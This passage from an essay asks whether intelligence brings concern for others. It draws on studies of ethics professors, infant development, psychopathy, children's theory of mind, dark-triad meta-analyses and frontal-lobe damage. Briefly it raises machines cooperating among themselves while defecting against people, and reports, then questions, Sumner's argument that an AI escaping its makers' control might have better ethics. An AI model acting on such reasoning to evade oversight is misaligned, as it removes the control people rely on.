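|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Over 30 days since contact with their mother | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
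| Reported giving at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference. Ethicists looked worse on one. Of the fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others. The two charity measures conflicted. Ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers, but when the researchers promised half the sample a $10 donation for replying, the promise detectably raised the response rate only among the other philosophers, from 59% to 67%. The ethicists' rate was 59% with or without the promise.

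A small benefit could go undetected in the separate comparisons, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also pooled them. Ethicists broke the norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them. Large studies of emails and conference manners dominate that calculation, but the rates are also close when every study is weighted equally, at 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers.

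The professors' opinions differed more than their conduct. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. Yet ethicists were about as likely as the other philosophers to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. Only 9% of ethicists thought that the typical professor had no duty to give to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups.

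In their 2011 paper, Schwitzgebel and Rust set out four simple hypotheses about moral reflection. It might improve both views and conduct, change neither, lead people to adjust their views to excuse what they already do, or lead them to moral truths that have no effect on their behaviour. The hypothesis that reflection changes neither fits poorly with the ethicists' stricter views, unless strict people are more likely to become ethicists in the first place. If reflection improved both, or led people to excuse their behaviour, ethicists' views and conduct should match unusually well, and overall they didn't. The correlation between views and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. The hypothesis that best fits these data is that reflection leads people to moral truths but they don't act on them.

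Ethicists' opinions about voting did match their voting records better than other professors' did, and on a secondary measure 27% of ethicists reported never eating mammals in a typical week, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 14% of other professors. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019), a German-language replication, surveyed 417 professors and found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues, but held stricter views on vegetarianism and reported acting accordingly. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in a study with the same main title, found no significant difference on most issues in mainland China; the exceptions were vegetarianism and paying academic membership fees. They had only 368 usable replies from 4,482 professors, and ethicists were about three times as likely as the others to respond, so their result deserves less weight.

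Singer and others have also published explicit arguments against eating meat. Perhaps reasoning does change people's behaviour a little when the argument is specific and they can easily act on it.

These studies compare educated people with other educated people, so they test the effect of moral reflection more directly than the effect of intelligence. They mostly cover small duties, and ethicists might be better at resisting a murderous ideology even if they leave just as many cups behind. But years of professional reflection made little measurable difference to these professors' behaviour, even though nearly all of them presumably began with ordinary human concern for others, and a machine without that concern would start from a worse position.

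The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected that anyone who believes goals are independent of intelligence can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes this objection, and a reader's comment on the essay answers it well. A child who steals without realising that it hurts the victim may stop after finding out, because the child already cares whether people suffer. Someone who doesn't care can learn the same fact and keep stealing. Education can therefore improve people a great deal if most of them already care about others but don't know how their actions affect them.

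### Whether ethics has improved with intelligence

Moral progress may not show up in individual professors if it takes centuries and involves whole societies. The economist Scott Sumner thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue with machines smarter than humans. He defended this view in 2025 in a conversation with Nate Soares and on the debate show Doom Debates.

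Bayesian Investor's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a blog post written in reply, splits the prediction in two. The blogger gives a probability of over 90% that cooperative agents with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, but is much less confident that those agents will cooperate with humans.

Machines could easily care about one another without caring about people. In the prisoner's dilemma with a concern weight λ, each machine in a group could have λ = 1 towards the other machines and λ = 0 towards people. The machines would then cooperate reliably among themselves and defect against people. An economist who measured only the machines' trade with one another would see a flourishing, trusting society.

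History supports the first part better than the second. Bayesian Investor notes that economic output and life expectancy are fairly objective measures of successful cooperation. People judge whether the moral circle has widened by their current standards, so history will look like moral progress even if moral views have only followed fashion. The post also compares how people treat cats and chickens. Most people seem to know that factory farming raises ethical problems, but their behaviour depends mainly on the price. The blogger has the impression that growing wealth has slightly improved the treatment of animals and growing intelligence hasn't. This is only an impression, but it fits the professors' attitudes to meat.

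According to Bayesian Investor's *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on history and society, not as eternal facts that intelligent beings discover. Sumner argues that an AI that escaped its makers' control might have better ethics than one that obeyed them. For example, an AI built by Nazis would empathise more with Jews if it did not share its makers' values.

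The example shows that obedience to bad people is dangerous, but a disobedient machine would still need a source of empathy. Bayesian Investor thinks that a wiser AI could correct the Nazis' morality by reasoning only if that morality contradicted itself. The blogger also doubts that whatever led humans to care about more beings would have the same effect on machines. People are kind to animals partly to show other people that they are trustworthy, and kindness to dogs does this better than kindness to octopuses because dogs visibly return affection. Superintelligent machines may have no use for such signals.

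A commenter on the first post adds that humans share an evolutionary history with the animals they pity, and that children grow up with pets and stories about animals that behave like people. The commenter expects machines to lack that background and therefore takes no reassurance from the trend. That probably goes too far for machines trained on human writing, which includes those stories. Bayesian Investor thinks that uncertainty about the moral circle is enough to lower a sensible estimate of the chance of catastrophe below 90%, but that lowering it to 50% or less would require analyzing the goals that training is likely to give the machines.

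## Whether understanding other minds produces concern

Most children comfort and help others long before they can follow a moral argument, so their concern can't come from ethical reasoning. It might come from learning to understand people, since it seems hard to see somebody's distress clearly and not care. A machine that could predict and persuade people would need that understanding too. If understanding produces concern, a very capable machine would come to care about people without anyone having to make it care.

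### Knowing what others feel and being moved by it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists usually test it with false beliefs. In one test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a ball in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, then moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has not separated what Sally believes from what is true. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies of such tasks because the findings conflicted. In the early studies, older preschoolers passed consistently and younger children failed, but later researchers found conditions in which three-year-olds did better.

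Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, such as a friend's sadness at not being invited to a party. Affective empathy is being moved by that feeling. Neither is the same as concern. Someone upset by a beggar's suffering may cross the road to avoid the distress, and a nurse who has stopped feeling patients' pain may still work hard to relieve it.

Theory of mind tells an agent how its actions affect others. The concern weight λ determines how much those effects count. Suppose a car dealer sells everyone a standard car, which is worth 1 to the dealer and 1 to the buyer. The dealer then gets better at reading people and notices that one buyer is terrified of breaking down. This opens up two more profitable sales:

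- An overpriced warranty is worth 5 to the dealer and −6 to the buyer, so the dealer values it at 5 − 6λ.
- A more reliable car is worth 2 to the dealer and 4 to the buyer, so the dealer values it at 2 + 4λ.

The dealer prefers to sell the reliable car only if λ is above 0.3. Below that, the dealer sells the warranty, and the buyer would be better off with a dealer who was worse at reading people. So anyone who hopes that understanding other minds will make agents kinder has to show that it raises λ.

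### Railton's argument from infant development

The philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that moral and general learning depend on each other, which Dung discusses, rests largely on how infants learn. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts with prediction. Control theorists have argued that nobody can regulate a system well without a model of it. An infant has to regulate its surroundings to get its needs met, and the most important things in those surroundings are people. So it has to build a model of people, and it does so in steps:

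- By nine months, infants can tell what someone is trying to do.
- Between 12 and 16 months, they connect means with goals, follow other people's attention and work out what a word or gesture refers to.
- In their second year, they try to help adults finish tasks that have gone wrong, even if the adult is a stranger and nobody has promised a reward.
- Over the next few years, they learn that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, know different things, hold false beliefs and hide their emotions.

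Railton thinks that an infant can't predict people well if it considers them only in relation to itself. Foraging animals make some maps of their territory that are centred on themselves and others that are not. Infants seem to represent people in a similar way. They notice who is competent and who helps others, not only who helps them, and use this to decide whom to learn from. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton calls these representations "quasi-moral", because moral judgement also requires looking at a situation from no particular person's point of view.

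Infants also have to trust before they have evidence. A baby can't check its eyesight without using its eyes, so it has to rely on them first and correct its mistakes later. Similarly, if it relied on nobody until they had proved reliable, it would miss the experiences that could teach it whom to trust. Railton compares this initial trust to cooperating on the first move of a game.

By age three or four, children draw on what they have learned when they resist authority. In the interview, Railton describes a substitute teacher who says that children in this classroom raise their hands before speaking, and the children go along with it. If the teacher says instead that they must jab a pencil into the child next to them, they refuse and explain that it would hurt.

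Railton also argues that adults use their understanding of people to make moral judgements. In classroom polls at the University of Michigan, about 80% of Railton's students say that one should divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one. About 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Some psychologists attribute the difference to a gut reaction against using physical force. But 60% to 70% also object to beckoning to a man from a distance so that he steps in front of the trolley. When Railton asks about a roommate who had done one of these things, most students say they would trust the roommate less after the pushing or the beckoning, but not after the diversion. They seem to judge an action partly by imagining the sort of person who would do it. Railton admits that these informal polls are only suggestive.

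If moral sensitivity and general intelligence have the same source in this way, removing one should damage the other. Railton cites research in which psychopathic people had serious problems with attention, impulse control and anticipating bad outcomes for themselves and others. He accepts that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but points out that exploiting a community is easier than building one.

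The argument is persuasive about moral knowledge but less so about concern. Railton's "responsiveness" includes acting on what one notices, but most of the evidence is about noticing. A con artist also needs an accurate, impartial understanding of who is trusting and who is lonely. In Railton's account, a machine without feelings could empathise, but it would have to both model other people's inner states and give "intrinsic weight" to their goals. The second requirement is concern, and the argument does not show that it follows from the first.

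Railton describes trust and cooperativeness as "priors", meaning dispositions that infants have from the start and that help them learn. If this is right, cooperativeness helps make a child intelligent, which is less reassuring than if intelligence made the child cooperative. It would still support the claim that intelligence cannot develop without concern, at least in helpless creatures that learn from the people around them. But trusting somebody is not the same as caring about them, and a language model doesn't have to gain a parent's help before it can learn, because it learns from text that billions of cooperative people have already written.

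### Sutskever's argument from shared circuits

Ilya Sutskever suggested a more direct link between understanding and concern in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wants companies to build an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He mentions mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing, and human empathy for animals. He thinks this empathy emerges because people model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way.

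He gives the argument in only a few sentences, but one can fill in the steps. An agent already has machinery for predicting what it will do and feel when it is hurt. It can predict somebody else by feeding that person's situation into the same machinery, which takes fewer resources than building a second set. But the machinery also drives the agent's own motives, so running it on another person's injury sets off some of the same reaction, and the agent starts to want the injury to stop.

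Some evidence from brain imaging supports the idea that understanding other minds produces concern. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* describes early imaging studies that found considerable overlap between the brain regions involved in feeling pain and those involved in seeing others in pain.

However, an agent that uses the same machinery for itself and for others has to keep track of which results are about itself and which are about others. A chess player can find the opponent's best reply by imagining playing the other side, and this doesn't make the player want the opponent to win, which would lead to worse play. Sharing the circuits that make predictions may be efficient, but so is keeping other people's goals separate from one's own. Reusing one's own circuits also works best for modelling similar creatures. A machine that has never felt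 pain has no pain circuit to reuse when it models a person with a broken leg.

Patel raised the different problem that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs. If there are trillions of them, an AI that cared equally about all sentient life would give humans only a tiny share of its concern. Sutskever agreed that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also said that developers would still have to make AIs care about sentient life, so he wasn't claiming that every intelligent system would do so by default. Some researchers have tried to train models to represent others the way they represent themselves.

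### Understanding without concern in psychopathy

Psychopathy offers a test of both arguments. Clinicians diagnose it with an interview-based checklist of 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and in the United States a score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 15% to 25% of adult prisoners and 1% of the general population meet the standard. Because the checklist includes lack of empathy, it is unsurprising that psychopathic people are callous, and the informative question is whether they understand the people they harm.

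Across the studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed, neither adults with psychopathy nor young people with callous and unemotional traits had trouble working out what others were thinking. The results for emotions were more mixed. Psychopathic adults could tell from a cartoon that one character loved something, but had difficulty judging whether the character loved the same thing as somebody else. Adolescents with strong callous traits were worse than others at saying what people in a 15-minute film of a dinner party were feeling.

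Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested whether psychopathic people use this ability without being asked. They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. The prisoners could see all the dots, but the figure sometimes had its back to some of them. On some trials, the prisoners had to say how many dots the figure could see, and on others how many they themselves could see. Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure's view is different, which suggests they take its perspective even when it is irrelevant.

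Prisoners with high psychopathy scores were as good as the others at reporting the figure's view. But when they reported their own, the figure's view interfered with their answers significantly less. Prisoners who showed less interference also tended to have more assault charges, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018). However, other psychologists have found similar interference in ordinary people when an arrow replaces the figure, so the task may partly measure how easily something irrelevant draws a person's attention.

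Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in the brain. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people during an experiment that Meffert describes in Medical Xpress (2013). The participants first watched film clips of hands touching, sometimes painfully, as they would watch a favourite film. They then watched the clips again while trying to feel what the actors felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find which brain regions responded. During the first viewing, those regions were less active in the psychopathic group than in the others. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to empathise. Christian Keysers, one of Meffert's co-authors, says in The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* that psychopathic people have a switch for empathy that seems to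 be off by default.

Even when highly psychopathic people imagine another person's pain, they may feel little concern. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 imprisoned men while they imagined painful accidents. The brains of the 37 men who scored 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist responded typically when they imagined the accident happening to themselves, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to someone else. When the men imagined someone else's accident, activity in the amygdala and insula was weaker in those with higher scores for callous and manipulative traits. Among the highly psychopathic men, those scores also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards. This doesn't prove that they enjoyed the thought, because the region is active in many other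 situations.

This counts against the shared-circuit argument. The men had working circuits for their own pain, and they followed an instruction to imagine another person's, but doing so didn't produce the usual reaction. Understanding also doesn't seem to require shared circuits. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 imprisoned psychopaths did about as well as 18 healthy people on tests of recognising emotions and inferring feelings, despite weaker activity in the amygdala and other regions. With only 11 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

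The evidence supports Railton's argument somewhat better. Psychopathic people have trouble with complicated emotional situations, perhaps because someone who ignores other people's feelings gets less practice at reading them. Most of these studies also took place in prisons, where one would expect to find the psychopathic people who are bad at anticipating consequences. But the impairment is modest compared with what one would expect from a deep shared root. Chang and colleagues think the pattern helps explain why psychopathic people can be so good at conning others. A con artist deliberately thinks about the victim's mind, whereas psychopathic people don't think about someone else's feelings when those feelings have no bearing on their goal.

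### What children do with a better theory of mind

Psychopathy has many symptoms, so studying it can't show what would happen if an ordinary person's understanding of other minds improved and nothing else changed. Researchers need an experiment to find that out. Theory of mind develops at about the same time as many other abilities, so, as South Carolina Public Radio (2015) explains, a correlation between theory of mind and lying wouldn't show that one causes the other.

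*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues, reports an experiment with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in a game of hide-and-seek. Each child hid a sticker, and an adult asked where it was. Children could keep the sticker by sending the adult to the wrong place, but these children kept pointing to the right one. The researchers randomly assigned them to training about either mental states, such as false beliefs, or physical concepts. The children taught about mental states began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later. The other group lied significantly less.

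These children had been honest because they didn't understand how to give someone a false belief, not because they cared about the adult. Once they understood, they used the knowledge to get stickers. But the stakes were tiny, and the researchers didn't measure concern, so the training may not have changed it. It is also unclear which part of theory of mind matters most for lying. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want and know different things predicted later lying, but understanding false beliefs did not.

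Children can use the same ability to help others. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hide-and-seek game so that a lie would benefit someone else. Among 109 children aged three to five, those who understood false beliefs better also told more of these lies.

If theory of mind produced concern for others, children who were better at it should be much more helpful. In *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, Imuta, Henry and colleagues pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helpful behaviour. This means differences in theory of mind account for less than 4% of the variation in helpful behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 children with above-average theory of mind would also be more helpful than average, compared with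 50 if there were no link.

Even that weak link need not mean that understanding creates concern. Most children already care about other people to some extent, and knowing more can help them act on that concern, as with the child who stops stealing after learning that it hurts the victim.

A bully may know exactly what hurts and do it anyway. In 1999, Jon Sutton and colleagues tested the common belief that bullies are socially clumsy. They had 193 children aged 7 to 10 listen to short stories and answer questions about what the characters were thinking and feeling. The children who led the bullying scored higher than their followers and the victims. They also scored higher than the children who defended the victims, even though the defenders presumably cared most about the victims. This doesn't show that social understanding makes children cruel, since leading a gang may simply take some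 skill.

### Concern without easy understanding in autism

Concern for others doesn't seem to depend simply on how well a person understands other minds. Many autistic people have difficulty reading other minds, at least on standard tests, and other people sometimes mistake this for coldness. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking but reported about as much empathy for victims of aggression as ordinary boys did. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but reported less empathy for victims.

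Patricia Lockwood and colleagues found the same contrast in the general population. *Dissecting empathy* distinguishes affective resonance, in which being aware of another person's emotion makes someone feel it too, from cognitive perspective-taking, which doesn't require any feeling. In a sample of 110 adults with an average age of about 22, those with more psychopathic traits showed less resonance but were no worse at perspective-taking, while those with more autistic traits were worse at perspective-taking but showed no less resonance. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a Portuguese study of 211 men, about half of them prisoners, in which psychopathic and autistic traits were not correlated.

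These studies rely partly on self-reports, and people who report sympathy may not actually help. Autistic people also vary greatly, and some do well on every test of theory of mind. Still, either part of empathy, recognizing what others feel or caring about it, can be weak while the other is intact. An autistic man may miss the signs that a colleague is upset, but be distressed and want to help when someone points them out. A psychopathic man may notice the signs and see a chance to exploit the colleague.

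### Where concern comes from

Chang and colleagues describe a long-term study in which theory of mind at four and a half didn't predict callous and unemotional traits at ten. In another, toddlers who responded to other people's distress with anger or hostility were more likely to have psychopathic traits at 23. There are very few such studies, but they suggest that a lack of concern starts with how a child reacts emotionally to others rather than with a failure to understand them.

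In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) offer an evolutionary explanation. They divide human values into motives that we share with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. Attachment, grief, playfulness and love belong to the mammalian part. A rat that carries its scattered pups back to the nest presumably does so without understanding what they believe. If caring for others is that old, humans had it before they became clever, as Singer's account also assumes.

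Primate species vary enough to test whether helping is more closely related to intelligence or to family life. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues reported a standard experiment on 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. They put food on a sliding board outside an enclosure. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but it couldn't hold the handle and reach the food at the same time, so it got no food by helping. The researchers then tested several possible explanations for how often each species did this, including brain size and how much animals other than the mother help look after infants.

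Shared infant care was by far the best predictor of how readily a species provided food for its group. Marmosets and tamarins, in which fathers and older siblings carry and feed the young, did so readily, as did human children. Chimpanzees rarely did, although a chimpanzee's brain weighs nearly 400 grams and a common marmoset's weighs about 8. The likely explanation is that infants who depend on many helpers are more likely to survive in helpful groups, so natural selection favours animals that provide for others without being asked.

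Fifteen species is a small sample, and several of the most helpful are close relatives. The result also depends on the kind of help. In experiments by Warneken and Tomasello, which Railton cites for the helpfulness of human infants, young chimpanzees also handed objects to people who were struggling to reach them. The food experiment measures behaviour, so it can't prove that marmosets care about each other. But the animals gained nothing by pulling the handle, so simple self-interest is an unlikely explanation. If brain size is even a rough guide to intelligence across these species, the more intelligent ones didn't give more unsolicited help.

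Natural selection explains why helpful motives would spread, but not how genes can build them into a brain. Sutskever raised this puzzle later in the same interview. He thinks evolution gave us the desire to be in good standing with other people, but he finds it mysterious how it did so. Genes could easily make us want food that smells good by connecting a smell sensor to the brain's reward system, but no sensor detects whether other people respect us or whether a friend is lonely. The brain has to work that out from a lot of information, and somehow the genes make it care about the answer. Sutskever considered whether evolution rewards activity at a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because some children who lose half their brain develop all the usual regions in the remaining half and still have these desires.

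## What human manipulators show

The bullies and con artists who understand their victims suggest a short argument about intelligence in general:

1. Some people are highly intelligent.
2. Some of those people manipulate others without any concern for them.
3. So an agent can be highly intelligent without concern for others.

Bernard Madoff illustrates the second premise. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock market, and for well over a decade he sent his clients statements of invented profits and paid their withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. Regulators examined his firm several times and missed the fraud. When it collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. His victims included friends and charities.

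Madoff may have loved his family, so his case shows only that an intelligent person can have no concern for his victims. One real case would be enough to show that intelligence requires no concern for anyone, but it would have to be an intelligent person whose concern weight λ is close to zero towards everybody. This is roughly what clinicians look for when they diagnose psychopathy.

A skilled manipulator who had lacked concern for others since early childhood would refute the claim that nobody can become intelligent without such concern. The case would also count against the claim that intelligence includes concern by definition, since few people would find it contradictory to call a callous swindler clever. Manipulators who ruin people for profit refute the claim that intelligent agents behave well, at least at human levels of intelligence. These cases don't refute the claim that intelligence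 and concern are correlated, since clever people could still be kinder than others on average.

### Intelligence and the dark triad

Psychologists have studied manipulative people mostly through three traits they call the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate people. A questionnaire on it might ask whether people agree that "it is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there". Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour.

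*Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* traces the idea that psychopaths are usually cleverer than average to Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy. The psychologists Robert Hare and Craig Neumann later concluded that there was little reason to believe it.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite predictions. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because they can limit the harm to themselves. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. The results supported neither hypothesis. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits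 (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) ran from −0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 143 studies and got much the same answer:

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.075 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.024 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | 0.025 | 2,634 |

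Only the correlation for psychopathy is statistically significant, and it is tiny. If psychopathy and intelligence both follow a bell curve, about 48 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence are above average in psychopathy, compared with 50 if there were no link.

Each review has a weakness that the other partly makes up for. O'Boyle and colleagues relied heavily on questionnaires, and a clever manipulator can presumably lie well on those. Most of Michels's evidence on psychopathy comes from the interview-based checklist, which is harder to cheat on. But researchers mostly use the checklist on offenders, so they tend to miss people clever enough to avoid conviction, whereas O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners. Since both reviews found almost no effect, neither problem is likely to be hiding a large one.

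The total score for psychopathy also combines parts that relate differently to intelligence. Michels found that the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal part goes with lower intelligence, while superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate are unrelated to it. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), another meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy as a whole. There, the interpersonal part, which includes charm and deceit, went with higher intelligence, and the affective part, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, with lower. The affective part comes closest in this literature to measuring a lack of concern for others, so this result gives some support to the claim of correlation.

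A few results are further from zero. When Michels pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32, although it was only about −0.1 within most of the studies. Michels suspects that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can also exaggerate a relationship, for example if people in one prison have both lower IQs and higher psychopathy scores than people in another. *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports correlations with IQ of −0.20 for narcissism, −0.24 for sadism and −0.02 for Machiavellianism in a sample of 701 people. Erceg and colleagues say they don't know why their results differ from the meta-analyses.

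Other studies suggest the opposite. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites work by Kowalski and colleagues in which more Machiavellian people had higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the review by O'Boyle and colleagues, the correlation between Machiavellianism and intelligence was 0.08 among students and −0.04 in the general population.

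### What a correlation near zero means

If intelligence made people care about others, callous manipulators should be much rarer among clever people than among everyone else. The meta-analyses provide at most very weak evidence of this. They don't support the view that intelligence makes people ruthless either, since clever people don't seem to be more exploitative.

A correlation near zero means that manipulators turn up at every level of intelligence, including the highest. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and 1% of them are psychopathic, which is the share that Chang and colleagues estimate for the general population. About 1.1 million adults will have an IQ of 130 or more. If both traits follow a bell curve, the number of psychopathic people in that very intelligent group depends on the correlation:

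- With no correlation, there would be about 11,000.
- With Michels's main estimate of −0.075, there would be about 7,000.
- With the −0.32 from the pooled raw scores, there would be about 700.

These numbers are rough, because traits may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. But even a correlation of −0.6, far stronger than any of these studies found, would leave two or three people. The argument's second premise therefore doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

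These studies measure how exploitative people are, and someone can score low on all three traits without caring much about anybody. Measuring a trait closer to concern would be a more direct test. Michels cites a 2014 study by Oh and colleagues that included the personality trait "honesty-humility", a tendency to be sincere and fair and not to exploit others. It was also unrelated to cognitive ability.

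### Emotional intelligence

Manipulating people may have little to do with solving puzzles on an IQ test. A swindler needs to notice that a client is lonely or afraid of looking stupid, which is closer to what psychologists call emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, use and manage emotions. If manipulators had a special talent, it would probably be emotional intelligence.

In *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) combined 38 studies, corrected the results for measurement error, and found the reverse. Emotional intelligence correlated at −0.29 with Machiavellianism, −0.17 with psychopathy and 0.02 with narcissism. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the −0.29 correlation means that about 41 of every 100 people with above-average emotional intelligence are above average in Machiavellianism.

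This is stronger evidence for a link between ability and concern than anything in the research on IQ. Some of the link, though, comes from how psychologists measure emotional intelligence. Many tests ask people to describe themselves, and Miao and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.85 between scores on these tests and a general factor of personality that reflects traits such as friendliness and dependability. We would expect friendly, dependable people to be less Machiavellian. But the correlation with Machiavellianism was just as strong, at −0.31, on tests that have right and wrong answers, like an IQ test, so the link isn't only due to how people describe themselves.

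Cognitive empathy, the ability to know what others feel, has a weaker correlation with Machiavellianism than emotional intelligence as a whole does. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis, reports that cognitive empathy correlates at −0.09 with Machiavellianism and −0.23 with psychopathy. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) still describes Machiavellians as having more empathy, which they exploit for selfish ends.

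*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation* covers 5,687 participants who were asked how often they manipulate others' emotions. People who rated their own emotional abilities highly reported manipulating others for selfish ends slightly more often (a correlation of 0.10). But people who scored higher on questionnaires that treat emotional intelligence as a personality trait reported making others feel worse less often (−0.16). Both emotional intelligence and manipulation were self-reported, and people who say they can play on others' feelings may not be good at it.

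Overall, manipulative people seem to be somewhat worse than others at handling emotions. If this is because they lack practice, as may be the case for psychopathic people, a manipulator with something to gain could catch up without coming to care about anyone.

### Normal test scores after brain damage

An IQ test measures how well someone solves problems that a psychologist has chosen and set out clearly. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, can ruin a person's life without impairing that ability.

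In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. He was a successful accountant, married with children and respected in his church. When he was 35, surgeons removing a brain tumour had to take out much of this region on both sides. His IQ afterwards was well above average. But he put his savings into a business with a partner of doubtful reputation, against everyone's advice, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs, and his wife divorced him. He then married a woman his family disapproved of, and that marriage also failed. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing the menus, the seating and the atmosphere. When Damasio's group later asked him about moral and social dilemmas, he reasoned about them well.

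EVR wasn't a manipulator, and he hurt himself more than he hurt anyone else. He stopped behaving decently and sensibly but kept the abilities that IQ tests measure, which shows that those abilities don't produce such conduct by themselves. His case is little help in deciding whether a person needs concern for others to become intelligent, because he grew up with an undamaged brain.

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported two cases that are more useful for that question, the patients with very early brain damage whom Fair and Fasko mention. One was a woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other was a man who had lost part of his frontal lobe to tumour surgery at three months. Both had normal IQs and grew up in stable, middle-class families with siblings who turned out well. The woman stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and had no lasting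 friendships. She had a baby at 18 and paid little attention to its needs. The man was a petty thief who also neglected his child. Neither showed much guilt.

Anderson's two patients also reasoned poorly about morality. Unlike EVR, they approached dilemmas as a ten-year-old might, mainly by asking how to avoid punishment. The region seems to help people learn morality in childhood, and an adult who loses it can apparently remember what is right without acting on it. In these two patients, the abilities that IQ tests measure developed normally, but moral understanding and concern did not.

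But these patients were also terrible at looking after themselves. The two who were injured early in life had no realistic plans for the future, couldn't hold down jobs and depended on others for money. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of achieving goals. By that definition, EVR was far less intelligent after his operation, though his IQ score didn't reflect the loss. So a defender of a link between intelligence and concern for others can say that the injury damaged both.

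### Whether manipulation works

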